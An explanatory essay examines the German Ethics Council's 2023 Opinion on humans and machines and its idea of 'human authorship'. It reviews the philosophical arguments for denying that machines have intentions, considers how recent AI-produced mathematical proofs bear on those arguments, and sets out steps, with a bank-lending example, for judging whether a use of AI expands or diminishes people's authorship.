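# Human authorship as the German Ethics Council's test for judging AI

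## What the Council was asked, and where its idea of authorship comes from

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an expert body that advises politicians and the public on ethical questions. According to DRZE's *German Ethics Council*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, it has 26 members from fields such as medicine, law, theology and philosophy, and its legal basis is a law that came into force in August 2007. The Council works mainly on the life sciences, but on 20 March 2023 it published *Mensch und Maschine*, a long text on artificial intelligence of the kind it calls an Opinion.

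In this Opinion, the Council judges every use of AI by its effect on "human authorship". The Council uses the phrase to mean a person's capacity to be the originator of their actions and of the life they lead, guided by reasons and answerable for the outcome, rather than the writing of texts.

### From the request to the rule

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the Council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had already set up two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital age, and Schäuble wanted a more fundamental basis for the debate. The working group's questions, listed on the German Ethics Council's project page, *Humans and Machines*, were accordingly philosophical. They asked which differences between humans and machines matter ethically,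 and what part concepts such as reason, autonomy and responsibility play in judging partly autonomous systems. The Council was not asked for a draft law and mostly left legal questions aside.

The Council questioned four researchers in public on 25 February 2021, and the transcript is *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021). Ulrike von Luxburg, a professor of machine learning theory at Tübingen, spoke first. She had gathered that members were curious about "strong AI", which in the Opinion means AI that has mental states and insight rather than merely simulating them. She said she saw no intelligence anywhere. A learning algorithm searches a space of possible functions for one that fits the training data, she explained, and people credit it with intelligence when the result astonishes them. She also urged the Council to concentrate on existing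 problems, such as biased data. The hearing took place 21 months before the release of ChatGPT, which the finished Opinion's introduction cites as a sign that the inquiry had become necessary.

The Council's central question is whether handing activities to machines expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. Alena Buyx, who chaired the Council at the time, turned this question into a rule in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (Buyx, 2023). She told the press that AI must expand people's development, authorship and options for action, and must not diminish them or replace human beings. She added that this sounds simple but is far from trivial.

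The Council would let a machine take over a task but not take the place of a person. Read literally, its ban on replacement would forbid more than that, because in the Opinion "replacing" is the end point of delegation, where a machine has taken over an activity completely. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and one of the Council's vice-chairs, said at Buyx's press conference that AI tools can replace teachers for vocabulary or arithmetic, as long as the personal relationship between teacher and pupil does not suffer.

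### What "Autorschaft" means

The Council uses two German words for its central idea. *Autorschaft* is the everyday word for authorship. *Handlungsurheberschaft* combines *Handlung*, an action, and *Urheber*, an originator. The German for copyright law is *Urheberrecht*, so readers may wrongly associate both words with books and songs. The Council explains both terms through an experience it considers universal, that people regard themselves and others as the originators of certain events and states of affairs.

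The German Ethics Council's official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), translates the pair of terms as "agency or authorship", and elsewhere translates *Handlungsurheberschaft* simply as "agency". This loses some of the meaning, because philosophers of technology often mean much less by agency. Luciano Floridi, whose theory the Council discusses, counts a system as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and requires intentions only for responsibility. An *Urheber* is the one to whom a deed is traced back and whom others can ask to account for it, so "originator" would have been a closer translation.

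Authorship in this sense is very different from authorship of a text, as an invented case shows. A caseworker reads a file, weighs it, decides to refuse a benefit and signs a letter drafted by software. She is the author of the refusal even though she didn't write the letter. Her colleague types every word of his letter himself but simply follows a risk score when deciding. In the Council's terms, he reacts more than he acts, so he is less fully the author of his decision.

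Authorship covers both single actions and whole lives. People who can originate actions can follow maxims they set themselves, and the Council treats this as the basis of autonomy. Someone who obeys an authority or keeps to a tradition is still an author as long as she can take a position towards it, for example by resisting or giving in. Authorship also extends beyond what a person intends. The Council holds a programmer of self-driving cars responsible for negligence if his mistake later injures someone and he could have foreseen and avoided it.

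### Reasons, freedom and responsibility

The Council's idea of authorship rests on a theory of action that starts from what it calls being affected by reasons. If Anna has promised to visit a friend, she has a reason to go, whether or not she feels like it. The Council holds that practical reasons like this one are normative in themselves and do not get their force from a person's desires. Theoretical reasons support beliefs in the same way that practical reasons support actions. The Council relies on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon here and does not argue for the view, although it is disputed. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think that a consideration gives someone a reason only if it serves something she wants. If they are right, a machine with goals and information is at least a little closer to having reasons than the Council allows.

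Reasons can conflict, as when Anna's father falls ill on the evening she is due to visit her friend and she has to weigh one claim against the other. On this account, ethical theory results from trying to make such weighing systematic. The Council holds that Anna's decision is her own only if she could have decided otherwise; without that ability there is neither authorship nor responsibility. Because she could have decided differently for other reasons, her friend may ask why she did not come, and she owes an answer.

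This is why the Council treats reason, freedom and responsibility as dependent on one another. Without reasons, Anna's choice would be a reflex or a random event. If she could not have chosen differently, weighing her options would have been pointless. Without responsibility, the norms of morality and law would only be instruments for steering behaviour, a view the Council attributes to the Viennese philosopher Moritz Schlick. The Council thinks they would also steer it badly. German criminal law already rests on the same assumptions. Section 20 of the Criminal Code excuses people who, because of a mental disorder, cannot see that an act is wrong or cannot act on that insight.

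In arguing that people are free in this sense, the Council relies mainly on Peter Strawson, the British philosopher who wrote *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson examined what he called reactive attitudes, the feelings people have in response to each other's conduct. We resent an injury only if we take the other person to be accountable and free, and we drop the resentment when we learn that she acted under coercion or in overwhelming fear. We forgive when we believe that she has seen the wrong and will not repeat it, and we are grateful for a kindness done without thought of gain. We can also view a person as a mere object to be managed, but only in special situations. The Council argues that if everyone did this all the time, the human form of life would disappear. It concludes that people cannot give up the practice of ascribing freedom and responsibility, however convincing the scientific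 theories against it may seem.

This is a good argument for treating each other as free, but a weaker one for the claim that people are free. It shows that people cannot live without treating each other this way, but they could still be wrong. The Council also departs from Strawson, who thought the attitudes he described needed no metaphysical justification and so wanted to keep determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix every event, out of the dispute. The Council adopts those attitudes but still requires a metaphysical justification, namely that people are able to decide otherwise.

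The best-known scientific challenge comes from the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In experiments published in the 1980s, he asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to use a fast clock to note when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up roughly a third of a second before the moment they reported. Some neuroscientists concluded that conscious decisions come too late to matter and that freedom is an illusion, though perhaps a socially useful one. The Council replies that such findings allow several interpretations and do not refute freedom. This seems right, if only because flexing a wrist at whim involves nothing to weigh and so is a poor model of Anna's evening.

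The Council's other reply goes further, stating that even if neurons realise every mental process, talk of neurons and talk of reasons belong to two levels of language that cannot conflict. If so, a complete physical description of a system, whether a brain or a computer, does not prove that the system lacks reasons. The Council therefore needs separate arguments against machine minds, and it offers some based on conscious experience, understanding and the body.

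Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher whom the Council names in a footnote, disputed the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In his 1969 thought experiment, Jones is making a decision. Unknown to him, a man called Black can interfere with his brain and will do so if Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Defenders of the older view reply that Black must rely on some early sign of what Jones will decide, and that at that point Jones still had an alternative. The debate has gone on for more than half a century, but the Council records only that some philosophers hold Frankfurt's position.

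If Frankfurt is right, the Council is wrong that there is no authorship without the ability to decide otherwise, and the three parts of the trio need not occur together. Jones can still be the author of his action, because he acts on reasons that are his own. Determinism also becomes less of a threat to authorship. But authorship would need a different measure, because the Council often measures it by people's options for action, and on Frankfurt's view more options need not mean more authorship. A doctor who has only one treatment available, but understands and endorses it, may be more the author of her decision than one who has ten and clicks on whatever the program ranks first.

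In the Opinion's fourth chapter, the Council reports a scale by the sociologist Werner Rammert, who grades activity by whether something can cause changes, whether it can also operate differently, and whether it can interpret and steer its own behaviour. According to Rammert, technical systems can reach the middle grade. A lending program that could have returned a different score "could have done otherwise" in this limited sense. The Council obviously has a richer ability in mind, that of deciding otherwise for reasons, so here too the reasons are what separate the author from the program.

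### The debt to digital humanism

Most of this also appears in Nida-Rümelin's own writing. In 2018 he and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld published *Digitaler Humanismus*, translated into English in 2022 as *Digital Humanism*. They reject the views that humans are machines and that machines are a kind of human. They see technology as an instrument for extending what people can do. In their view, people set the ends, and software has neither a mind nor responsibility.

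The Opinion has the same structure. One section is titled "Der Mensch als Maschine – die Maschine als Mensch?" (the human as machine, the machine as human?), and there the Council cites the 2018 book for the idea of the world as one all-embracing algorithm. At Buyx's press conference, Nida-Rümelin presented the philosophical part and spoke of a "doppelte Frontstellung", a stand on two fronts, against these two pictures. He said that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. He also explained that the Council writes "Künstliche Intelligenz" with a capital K throughout, as a proper name, so that nobody takes the intelligence literally.

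His position in the working group made such influence easy. Buyx introduced him as one of its spokespeople, alongside the philosopher Judith Simon; the German Ethics Council's *Press release 02/2023* (2023) lists him as the group's vice-chair. In its footnotes, the Council cites some thirty pages of his *Eine Theorie praktischer Vernunft* (A Theory of Practical Reason) for the concept of authorship, and his earlier book on human freedom, alongside Strawson and Christine Korsgaard, for the two levels of language. The bibliography lists at least nine works that he wrote or co-wrote. The chapter on schools, too, rests on a concept of education centred on the ability to be the author of one's life. When asked in 2023 how ChatGPT fitted into this picture, he treated it as a reason to rethink which knowledge and skills pupils need.

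Still, the Opinion draws on more than his book. The footnote on authorship also cites the Council's 2017 Opinion on big data and health, from before he became a member. The new Opinion follows Franz-Josef Bormann, a theologian on the Council, in tracing the belief in thinking machines to behaviourism and functionalism, theories that explain the mind by behaviour or by function. The fourth chapter, on how people and technology shape each other, comes from a different tradition.

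Much of that chapter draws on Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in Karlsruhe who headed the Bundestag's office for technology assessment. He joined the Council in February 2021, and the public hearing was his first session. According to Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he brought to the working group his knowledge of technological change and its assessment. The Council cites him on the old dispute over whether technology follows its own dynamic, to which people must adapt, or whether people make it by their decisions and could make it differently. The Council finds both views too simple and describes a co-evolution of people and technology. For example, people plan a transport network for their own purposes, and once it exists, it influences where they live and where firms open.

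This is hard to reconcile with the picture of technology as an instrument. A hammer hardly changes its owner's purposes, but software may change them if it offers some options and leaves out others, or if people consult it so often that they stop forming a view first. In that case, it is not enough to insist that people set the ends. The Council concedes that the sociological theories in the chapter can conflict with its own philosophy of action, but it keeps both. The philosophy explains why authorship matters, and Grunwald's side of the Opinion explains how people can lose some of it without anyone intending that: they get used to a tool, accept its defaults and after a while can hardly imagine working without it. The Council admits that there are few data to support the larger fear that human thought is gradually adapting to the requirements of software.

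## Who can count as an author, and why the Council excludes machines

The Council excludes machines from authorship because, in its view, they have no intentions. Its reasoning runs through two chapters of the Opinion, but the core fits into four steps:

1. To act, in the narrow sense, is to do something purposively, intentionally and under one's own control.
2. Machines have no purposes or intentions of their own, so they do not act.
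3. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility.
4. Responsibility for what a machine does therefore falls on the people behind it, such as those who develop it, promote it or use it.

The Council's case for excluding machines rests almost entirely on the claim that they have no intentions. In the full German text, the Council first says that if one assumes this, one cannot ascribe actions to machines. Two pages later, it states the claim as fact. The Council also argues that reserving the word "action" for humans stops the number of supposed actors from growing and keeps concepts distinct. This practical argument supports a choice of vocabulary but leaves open whether a machine could have intentions.

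A footnote on explanation creates a further difficulty. The Council writes there that an action can be explained by its purpose or by its causes, and that the choice depends on which explanation suits the context rather than on which is true. It says this only about actions. But people explain a chess program's moves by purpose all the time (it gave up the bishop to get at the king), and in the context of a game no other explanation is as useful. The Council treats such talk as anthropomorphism, so it needs another reason why purposes are real in human actions but only a manner of speaking when applied to the program's moves.

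The Council also moves too quickly from action to responsibility. It says that if machines could act, they would be capable of responsibility too, and people would then have to treat them as persons. But a four-year-old who hides her brother's shoes does it on purpose, and nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. The provision of German criminal law that the Council cites also excuses people who may have acted intentionally. Intention may be necessary for responsibility, but it is not enough. So the Council could be wrong about machine intentions and still be right that only people can answer for what machines do.

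### Judgement, practical reason and the living body

To show what machines lack, the Council examines reason, which it divides into theoretical and practical. Theoretical reason aims at true judgements, and the Council concedes that it has some likeness to AI, since both involve learning, drawing inferences, following rules consistently and connecting stored information. But it says no technical substitute exists for the human practice of judgement, because AI systems do not understand meaning, direct their thought at anything or refer to a reality beyond language. Someone who judges that the milk has gone off has a particular carton in mind and has probably smelled it, whereas a language model, on this view, has only the sentence and its relations to other sentences.

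The Council's evidence was partly empirical. It pointed to the mistakes that even very good language systems made and inferred that their performance could not rest on understanding. It cited GPT-3, a model from 2020, as an example of a system with a broadening range, so this part of its case became outdated quickly.

The Council describes practical reason, which aims at acting well over a whole life, as a bundle of abilities, and picks out eight. A head teacher deciding whether to expel a boy for hitting a classmate would draw on all of them. She has to understand moral words such as "cruel" and "ought" (1). She needs to see how this case differs from similar ones and empathize with both children (2), weigh the safety of one against the schooling of the other (3), and apply the school's rules thoughtfully, developing them where they do not fit (4). She often has to grasp a complicated situation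 quickly and intuitively (5), then decide what kind of case it is and which option to take (6). The parents will expect reasons that do not simply serve her own interests (7). She must also control her anger well enough to do what she has judged right (8).

The Council says that AI may well match parts of this list, especially the ability to follow rules. Its main objection is that the eight abilities work only in combination, as parts of a living human being who grew up among others. The head teacher's sympathy affects which facts she notices, and her experience of children affects how she reads the rules. The Council borrows the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's distinction between the *Körper*, the body as a physical object, and the *Leib*, the living body that feels and moves. A robot has only a *Körper*. The Council also follows the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that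 insight and desire are intertwined in moral experience from the start. This is meant to explain how merely seeing a reason can move a person to act, whereas a program might list every reason for visiting a sick friend without being moved to go.

This is a convincing description of people, but it does not show that every possible reasoner must work in the same way, and the Council offers little further argument for that. It contrasts algorithms, in which the relation between rule and case is settled in advance, with human judgement, in which the case helps to determine what the rule means. This account of algorithms fits a program that calculates housing benefit much better than it fits a neural network, because a network gets whatever rules it follows from training on cases.

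The Council also concludes from the role of the body that thinking cannot be simulated and that AI development will therefore reach a limit. Yet three pages later it expects software to simulate human abilities more and more, and in many cases to surpass them. The two claims are consistent if machines could copy every ability without ever thinking. But then engineers would not notice the limit, and no machine's success or failure could count as evidence for it.

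### Super-Spartans, bats and the Chinese Room

The Council opposes behaviourism and functionalism in philosophy. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if questioners cannot reliably tell a machine's answers from a person's, there is no reason to deny that the machine thinks. The Council traces this view to logical behaviourism, the theory that a mental state is nothing more than a tendency to behave in certain ways. Pain, for instance, would be a tendency to cry out or weep when hurt.

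Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, replied by imagining "super-Spartans", people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. If pain were only a pattern of behaviour, they would have no pain, which is absurd. The example works well against behaviourism because it shows that there can be pain without the behaviour. An actor who screams on stage would have been a better example for the Council, because to exclude machines it needs a case where the behaviour is present and the mental state is missing.

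Functionalists avoid the problem of the super-Spartans by allowing for inner states. They define pain by its role. Injury causes it, and it causes distress and a wish to make it stop, whether or not it shows. Since different materials can play the same role, a computer could in principle have mental states too. Putnam himself helped develop this theory and later gave it up.

The Council first cites Thomas Nagel against functionalism. Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. People can study how a bat navigates by echoes, but they cannot know how this feels to the bat. Nagel accepted that mental states cause behaviour and that one can describe their functions, but he denied that such a description is complete, because it leaves out the experience. This is a serious objection to functionalism, but it does not give the Council grounds for excluding machines. If nobody can observe experience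 from outside, nobody can establish from a machine's function that it has none. It is also unclear how much intentions depend on experience, since a woman who intends to retire at 65 still has that intention while asleep.

The other argument is John Searle's Chinese Room, which the Council tells in an unusual version. People pass numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person inside knows no Chinese, but she has ready-made answers and a table that matches them to the numbers. Her answers make sense, so the people outside think she understands. The Council says that neither she nor the room as a whole understands Chinese, though whoever drew up the table must have. It concludes that software in general has no grasp of meaning, understands nothing and decides nothing.

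Searle's original room, from 1980, contained a rulebook for manipulating symbols, which is much closer to a computer program. The best-known reply is that the person is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and records, might understand Chinese even if she does not. Searle answered that she could memorise the rulebook and do everything in her head, and would still know no Chinese. His critics think she would then be running a second system whose understanding she does not share. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the Council denies in half a sentence that the room understands.

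Its look-up table makes that denial easy to accept only because the table is so unlike a modern AI system. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if very few of them are sensible questions, nobody could prepare an answer to each. A system that answers new questions has to work out the answers, and no Chinese speaker wrote the rules a trained network uses to do so. In its English summary, the German Ethics Council notes that even experts with full access to the code cannot entirely follow the strategies an algorithm derives in training. A defender could say that the understanding comes from the millions of people who wrote the training texts, which is plausible for small talk in Chinese but less so for an answer that no human had ever found.

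### How far the exclusion reaches

When the Council excludes machines from authorship, it sometimes speaks only about existing systems and sometimes about anything a computer could ever do. The table lists its wordings in order of strength and shows where they occur in the English summary and the German text.

| Reach | What the Council claims | Where | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems to date | AI lacks understanding, intentionality and reference to the world; machines cannot act at the present stage of development | Summary, paragraph 31; German text, page 176 | The mistakes and limits of AI systems up to 2023 |
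| Foreseeable future | Treating machines as persons would be inappropriate | Summary, paragraph 43 | A forecast of technical progress |
| Doubtful for any machine | It is questionable whether a machine could ever have a coherent practice guided by reasons | Summary, paragraph 56 | The eight abilities, their dependence on one another and their roots in social life |
| Ruled out in principle | Nobody can simulate thinking as such; software has no grasp of meaning | Summary, paragraph 55; German text, page 156 | The argument from the living body; the Chinese Room |

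Putnam's and Nagel's arguments do not directly support any of these claims. If the arguments succeed, they show that good behaviour or the right function does not prove that something has a mind, which is a reason to be cautious about machines rather than to exclude them.

The variation probably reflects disagreement within the Council. According to one footnote, members could not agree whether a statement about AI applied only to current and foreseeable systems or in principle. Public statements tended to omit such qualifications. In the Council's press release, Nida-Rümelin said that AI "cannot substitute human intelligence, responsibility, or judgment", without limiting the claim to current or foreseeable systems.

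The Opinion's claim about systems to date dates from March 2023 and needs checking again with every generation of models. Its claims of principle cannot go out of date in the same way, but they rest on the arguments that philosophers dispute most.

### Agents without intentions

The Council also discusses three theorists who are more willing to call machines agents. The French sociologist Bruno Latour went furthest. In actor-network theory, which he helped to found, anything that makes a difference to what happens can count as an actor, including a speed bump that makes drivers brake. The Council finds this useful for observation, because a demanding concept of action can hide how much objects influence people. But it criticizes Latour for leaving the link between action and responsibility open.

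The sociologist Werner Rammert, whose scale of activity came up earlier, seeks a middle position. He describes agency as distributed between people and machines, but he reserves intentionality, the highest level of his scale, and the responsibility that comes with it for people.

Luciano Floridi's theory of "distributed morality" deals with harm that nobody intended. Suppose one agency supplies slightly outdated data, a program weights them in a defensible way and a clerk approves the result, so a family loses its benefits. Each contribution may be harmless by itself, and the wrong comes only from their combination. Floridi would call the program accountable but not responsible. In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders explained that holding such an agent accountable could mean modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. The Council objects that somebody must still bear responsibility and suggests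 the operators, who chose to use the system.

Rammert and Floridi are closer to the Council than their vocabulary suggests. Both agree with it that machines lack intentions and that responsibility requires them, so the disagreement is mostly about whether machines can still be called "agents". Floridi kept this position in *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025), where he describes AI as a new form of agency that gets results without understanding or intentions.

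Philosophers who think that machines can have intentions pose a greater threat to the Council's argument. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend such a view for "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. An agent that records a plan to hold a party goes on to invite guests, and adjusts when something gets in the way. They argue that, on the leading theories of belief and desire, states that represent the world and guide behaviour in this way are beliefs and desires. The Council could reject those theories as too close to functionalism. But its own definition of action mentions only purpose, intention and control, so it would have to show that intentions require experience or a living body. Its discussion of Nagel and the *Leib* does not show this.

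### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics is a good test of the Council's claim about theoretical reason because its results are hard to fake. One result concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the fastest known deterministic algorithm for finding them was one published by Bernard Chazelle in 2000. For a network with *n* points and *m* links, its running time is proportional to *m* times α(*m*, *n*), a function that grows so slowly that it hardly exceeds 4 in practice. Algorithms that use random choices already avoided this extra factor. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that also avoids it.

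The three signed the paper but wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the remark about AI on his blog that month.

Nine days later Anthropic published a paper with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. The answer is no, and the paper gives a counterexample in five pages. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal research model was working on the problem on 5 November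 when it read a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest question. It found the proof on 14 November. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, whereas Claude coupled copies of one block through small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording.

Finding the construction took more than the consistent rule-following that the Council was willing to grant to machines. The proof checker Lean follows rules when it confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Finding the construction also required choosing, among endless possibilities, the change to someone else's idea that would work. We would call that good judgement if a mathematician had done it. So, as a claim about what machines can do, "no technical substitute" for judgement is no longer true in mathematics.

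The Council can still say that the model did not understand its proof, but it can hardly dismiss the successes of language models as irrelevant after using their mistakes as evidence that they lacked understanding. If understanding a proof means being able to explain it, adapt it and see how its steps depend on each other, the evidence from mathematics now suggests that the models understand proofs. If understanding also requires experience, neither the theorems models prove nor their mistakes from 2023 can settle whether they understand.

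Reference to a reality beyond language is harder to test in this way, since the objects of mathematics are abstract. A similar question still arose when the proof was checked. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, Lean guarantees that the formal statement is proved, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. Anthropic's files list small differences between the two versions, such as a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the formal definitions back to basic ones and confirmed that they describe a Hilbert space rather than some easier case. The audit also re-ran the proof through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. Someone has to compare the symbols with what mathematicians mean by them, and for now people take responsibility for doing so, though it is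 not obvious that only people could.

As for intentions, a defender of the Council will say that the purpose came from Anthropic's staff. It certainly did in an earlier case. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that an employee had challenged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude did not prove it then, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Nobody had asked for that particular result. And a doctoral student who works on a problem chosen by her supervisor is still acting, so people can have purposes of their own without having invented them. Having such purposes may mean being able to take a position towards them, as the Council says of people who obey an authority, and a proof gives little indication of whether Claude can do that.

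The two papers also show how different producing a result can be from answering for it. Khanna, Putterman and Song did not produce the main ideas of their paper, but they answer for it because they checked the argument and put their names to it. They resemble the caseworker who signs a letter drafted by software, except that the software also supplied most of the reasons. Bylines do not reliably show who produced a result. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), a November report, credits a mathematician at Anthropic with a result and presents Claude as his tool, but less than two weeks later Claude was the named author.

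An earlier attempt at the same problem shows what answering for a proof involves. In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days, a gap came to light that they could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work.

Claude can do some of this. After the August result, Anthropic published Claude's account of how it reached the result, and Claude revised its paper to make the proof clearer. But if the December proof had contained a gap like the one in 2013, Anthropic would have had to withdraw it, and Anthropic's reputation would have suffered. A promise like Gallardo and Cowen's would mean little from Claude, because Anthropic decides what Claude publishes and when a new model replaces it.

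## How to judge whether a use of AI expands or diminishes authorship

The Council never turns its criteria into a procedure. They appear in three different chapters of the Opinion, and the Council does not say which to apply first. The seven steps below use the Council's material, but the order is not the Council's own:

1. Name the activity that people hand over, and say whether the machine replaces them narrowly, partly or wholly.
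2. List everyone affected, and separate those who decide from those they decide about.
3. Record what each group can do now that it could not do before, and what it can no longer do.
4. Look for dependence, pressure to adapt, closed options and lost skills.
5. Establish who answers for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm.
6. Check that the use is transparent to those affected, that responsibility is clear, that people can follow how the system works, and that someone watches for slow side effects.
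7. Apply the fixed limits on replacing people.

The limits come last because readers usually need the earlier steps to tell whether a machine has replaced a person or only helped one. Anyone who can already see that a project breaks a limit can skip the remaining steps.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a savings bank buys a program that reads loan applications from self-employed people and predicts who will repay. A loan officer collects documents, estimates the risk, talks to the applicant, decides and explains her decision, so "lending" is too broad a description of what the bank hands over. If the program only estimates the risk, it replaces her narrowly. If it also collects the documents and proposes terms, it replaces her in part. If applicants get an answer without any officer seeing the file, it replaces her wholly. The medical chapter of the Deutscher Ethikrat's full text uses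 a similar scale and treats it as a continuum, partly because the wish for efficiency leads people to hand over the next step as well.

How much of a task AI takes over does not by itself show whether anyone has lost authorship. Handing over all the data entry may not diminish anyone's authorship, while a risk estimate that is only a small part of the work can determine the whole decision if the officer always follows it.

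The bank's managers exercise their own authorship when they choose to hand the work over. The Council's central ethical question is therefore how their choice affects other people, above all those the bank decides about. The officer belongs on both sides of the list, because she decides about applicants and the managers decide about her work. The list should also include people who never appear in the bank's files, such as a florist who does not apply because she fears what the program might infer from her account. The Council calls it a chilling effect when people change their behaviour because they think someone may be watching.

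The gains are usually easy to see. Applicants may get an answer within an hour, and the Council expects people to judge better when software reduces the influence of their tiredness, ambition or corruptibility. Losses are harder to spot, because whoever designs the software also decides which options its users have. For example, roadworks might close a baker's street for eight months and ruin his accounts for the year. If the application form has no field for this, he cannot mention it and the officer may never find out.

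Any such record also needs a point of comparison, and the Council does not specify one. The program may look worse than an ideal loan officer but better than the real ones, who may have turned down women or immigrants for years. The Council notes that analysing past decisions can expose such discrimination. It seems fairest to compare the program with the officers' actual decisions, and then to ask whether better training or simpler software would have helped the applicants more.

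### How authorship shrinks without anyone choosing it

The Council says that people replace human work with machines on purpose, but that three other kinds of loss need no intention at all.

The first is dependence. Once the program works, the bank hires fewer people who can assess a business on their own, and it connects the program to its other systems. Each step makes sense when the managers approve it. After five years they can no longer switch the program off, even if they discover a serious fault. The Council counts this as a loss of authorship because people who depend on a system have to keep it running, and because failures and hackers can then do them more harm.

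Applicants also come under pressure to adapt. They learn what raises their score and run their businesses accordingly, perhaps by giving up a seasonal trade that makes their income look unstable. The Council calls this a "looping effect," the philosopher Ian Hacking's term for when a classification changes the people it classifies. This can also make the predictions less accurate, since the program learned from people who did not yet know about it.

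Finally, a new option can lead to the loss of older ones. If most of a bank's customers apply through an app and the bank closes its advice desk, people without smartphones can no longer apply. The Council regards some of this as normal change, but points out that the people who benefit are often not the ones who lose out. Early design choices can also outlast the reasons for them. The Council's example is the keyboard layout, which was meant to stop the levers of mechanical typewriters from jamming and is still used today.

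Lost skills need a separate check. An officer who rarely assesses a business herself gets worse at it. If she also trusts the program more than herself, she practises even less, so the two causes reinforce each other. The Council admits that almost every tool weakens some skill in its users. It worries about skills that are critical to society or that people would suddenly need if the technology failed, and suggests allowing some systems only if their users keep training. The bank could have its officers decide one application in twenty before they see the score. This would keep them in practice and show how far their judgement was moving towards the program's.

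All this can happen while the officer formally keeps the last word. People often trust a calculated result more than a colleague's opinion, so the program can gradually come to make the decisions in practice. The Council mentions warning notices as one remedy. A more interesting one is to make professionals give reasons for following a recommendation. In most offices, officers have an incentive to follow the program, because they must explain themselves if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the program if they follow it. The danger of requiring reasons is that officers will soon use the same standard sentence in every file.

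### Who answers for what

Since machines cannot bear responsibility, the Council asks which people do. It breaks responsibility down into five parts, which form the columns of the table below. It also distinguishes three levels at which someone can answer, namely individuals, organisations and the state. By "multi-actor responsibility" it means dividing responsibility sensibly among all of them. For the savings bank, the division might look like this:

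| Who | For what | To whom | Before whom | Under which norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Designing and testing the program | The bank and its applicants | Courts and regulators | Product law and anti-discrimination law |
| The bank's managers | Choosing the program and the score below which it advises refusal | Applicants and staff | Courts and financial supervisors | Banking law and data protection law |
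| Loan officer | Checking the recommendation and deciding the case | The applicant | Her manager and her own conscience | The bank's rules and the duty to treat people fairly |
| Legislators | Making the rules for automated lending | Citizens | Voters and the constitutional court | The constitution |

Without such a table, each party may refer the baker to another. The officer says that the program advised against the loan, the software company says that the bank chose the cut-off score, and the managers say that the officer made the final decision. All three statements can be true. The table helps by showing what each of them is responsible for. The managers cannot reduce their responsibility for the cut-off score by blaming the officer, who never chose it.

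People are also responsible for both past and future actions. Before the launch, nobody knows exactly what the program will do, so the Council holds that people must also answer for acting under uncertainty. The last column remains difficult because the Council asks who has the authority to decide which norms apply to AI, and who checks how its burdens and benefits are distributed, but does not settle these questions.

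### Four requirements and three limits

The Council names four requirements for any transfer of human work to AI. People should know how decisions about them are made. Someone must clearly be responsible, such as the operator or whoever chose to hand the work over. It must be possible to check whether the system serves its purpose. And someone has to notice creeping dependence and loss of authorship early enough to correct them.

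The German Ethics Council says in its English summary that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for control and accountability. A company can hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and even a simple decision tree doesn't help if nobody checks it. A bank can also take full responsibility for a program whose calculations nobody can trace, but it then has to justify the opacity, for instance by showing that the possible harm is small or that the predictions are much more accurate.

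This need not contradict the third requirement, because testing can show whether a program serves its purpose even if nobody can trace each result. How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking. In the Council's example, a woman who has been refused a loan wants to know why, while a regulator needs to find out whether the software disadvantages women in general.

The fixed limits are meant to hold whatever the benefits. The Council forbids completely replacing people wherever the purpose of an activity requires a personal encounter. Whether it does depends heavily on how one describes the purpose. The bank may not need an encounter if it lends only to be repaid with interest, but it probably does if it also wants to help people start sensible businesses. A bank that wanted to automate everything could choose the narrower description, so those affected should have a say from the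 first step.

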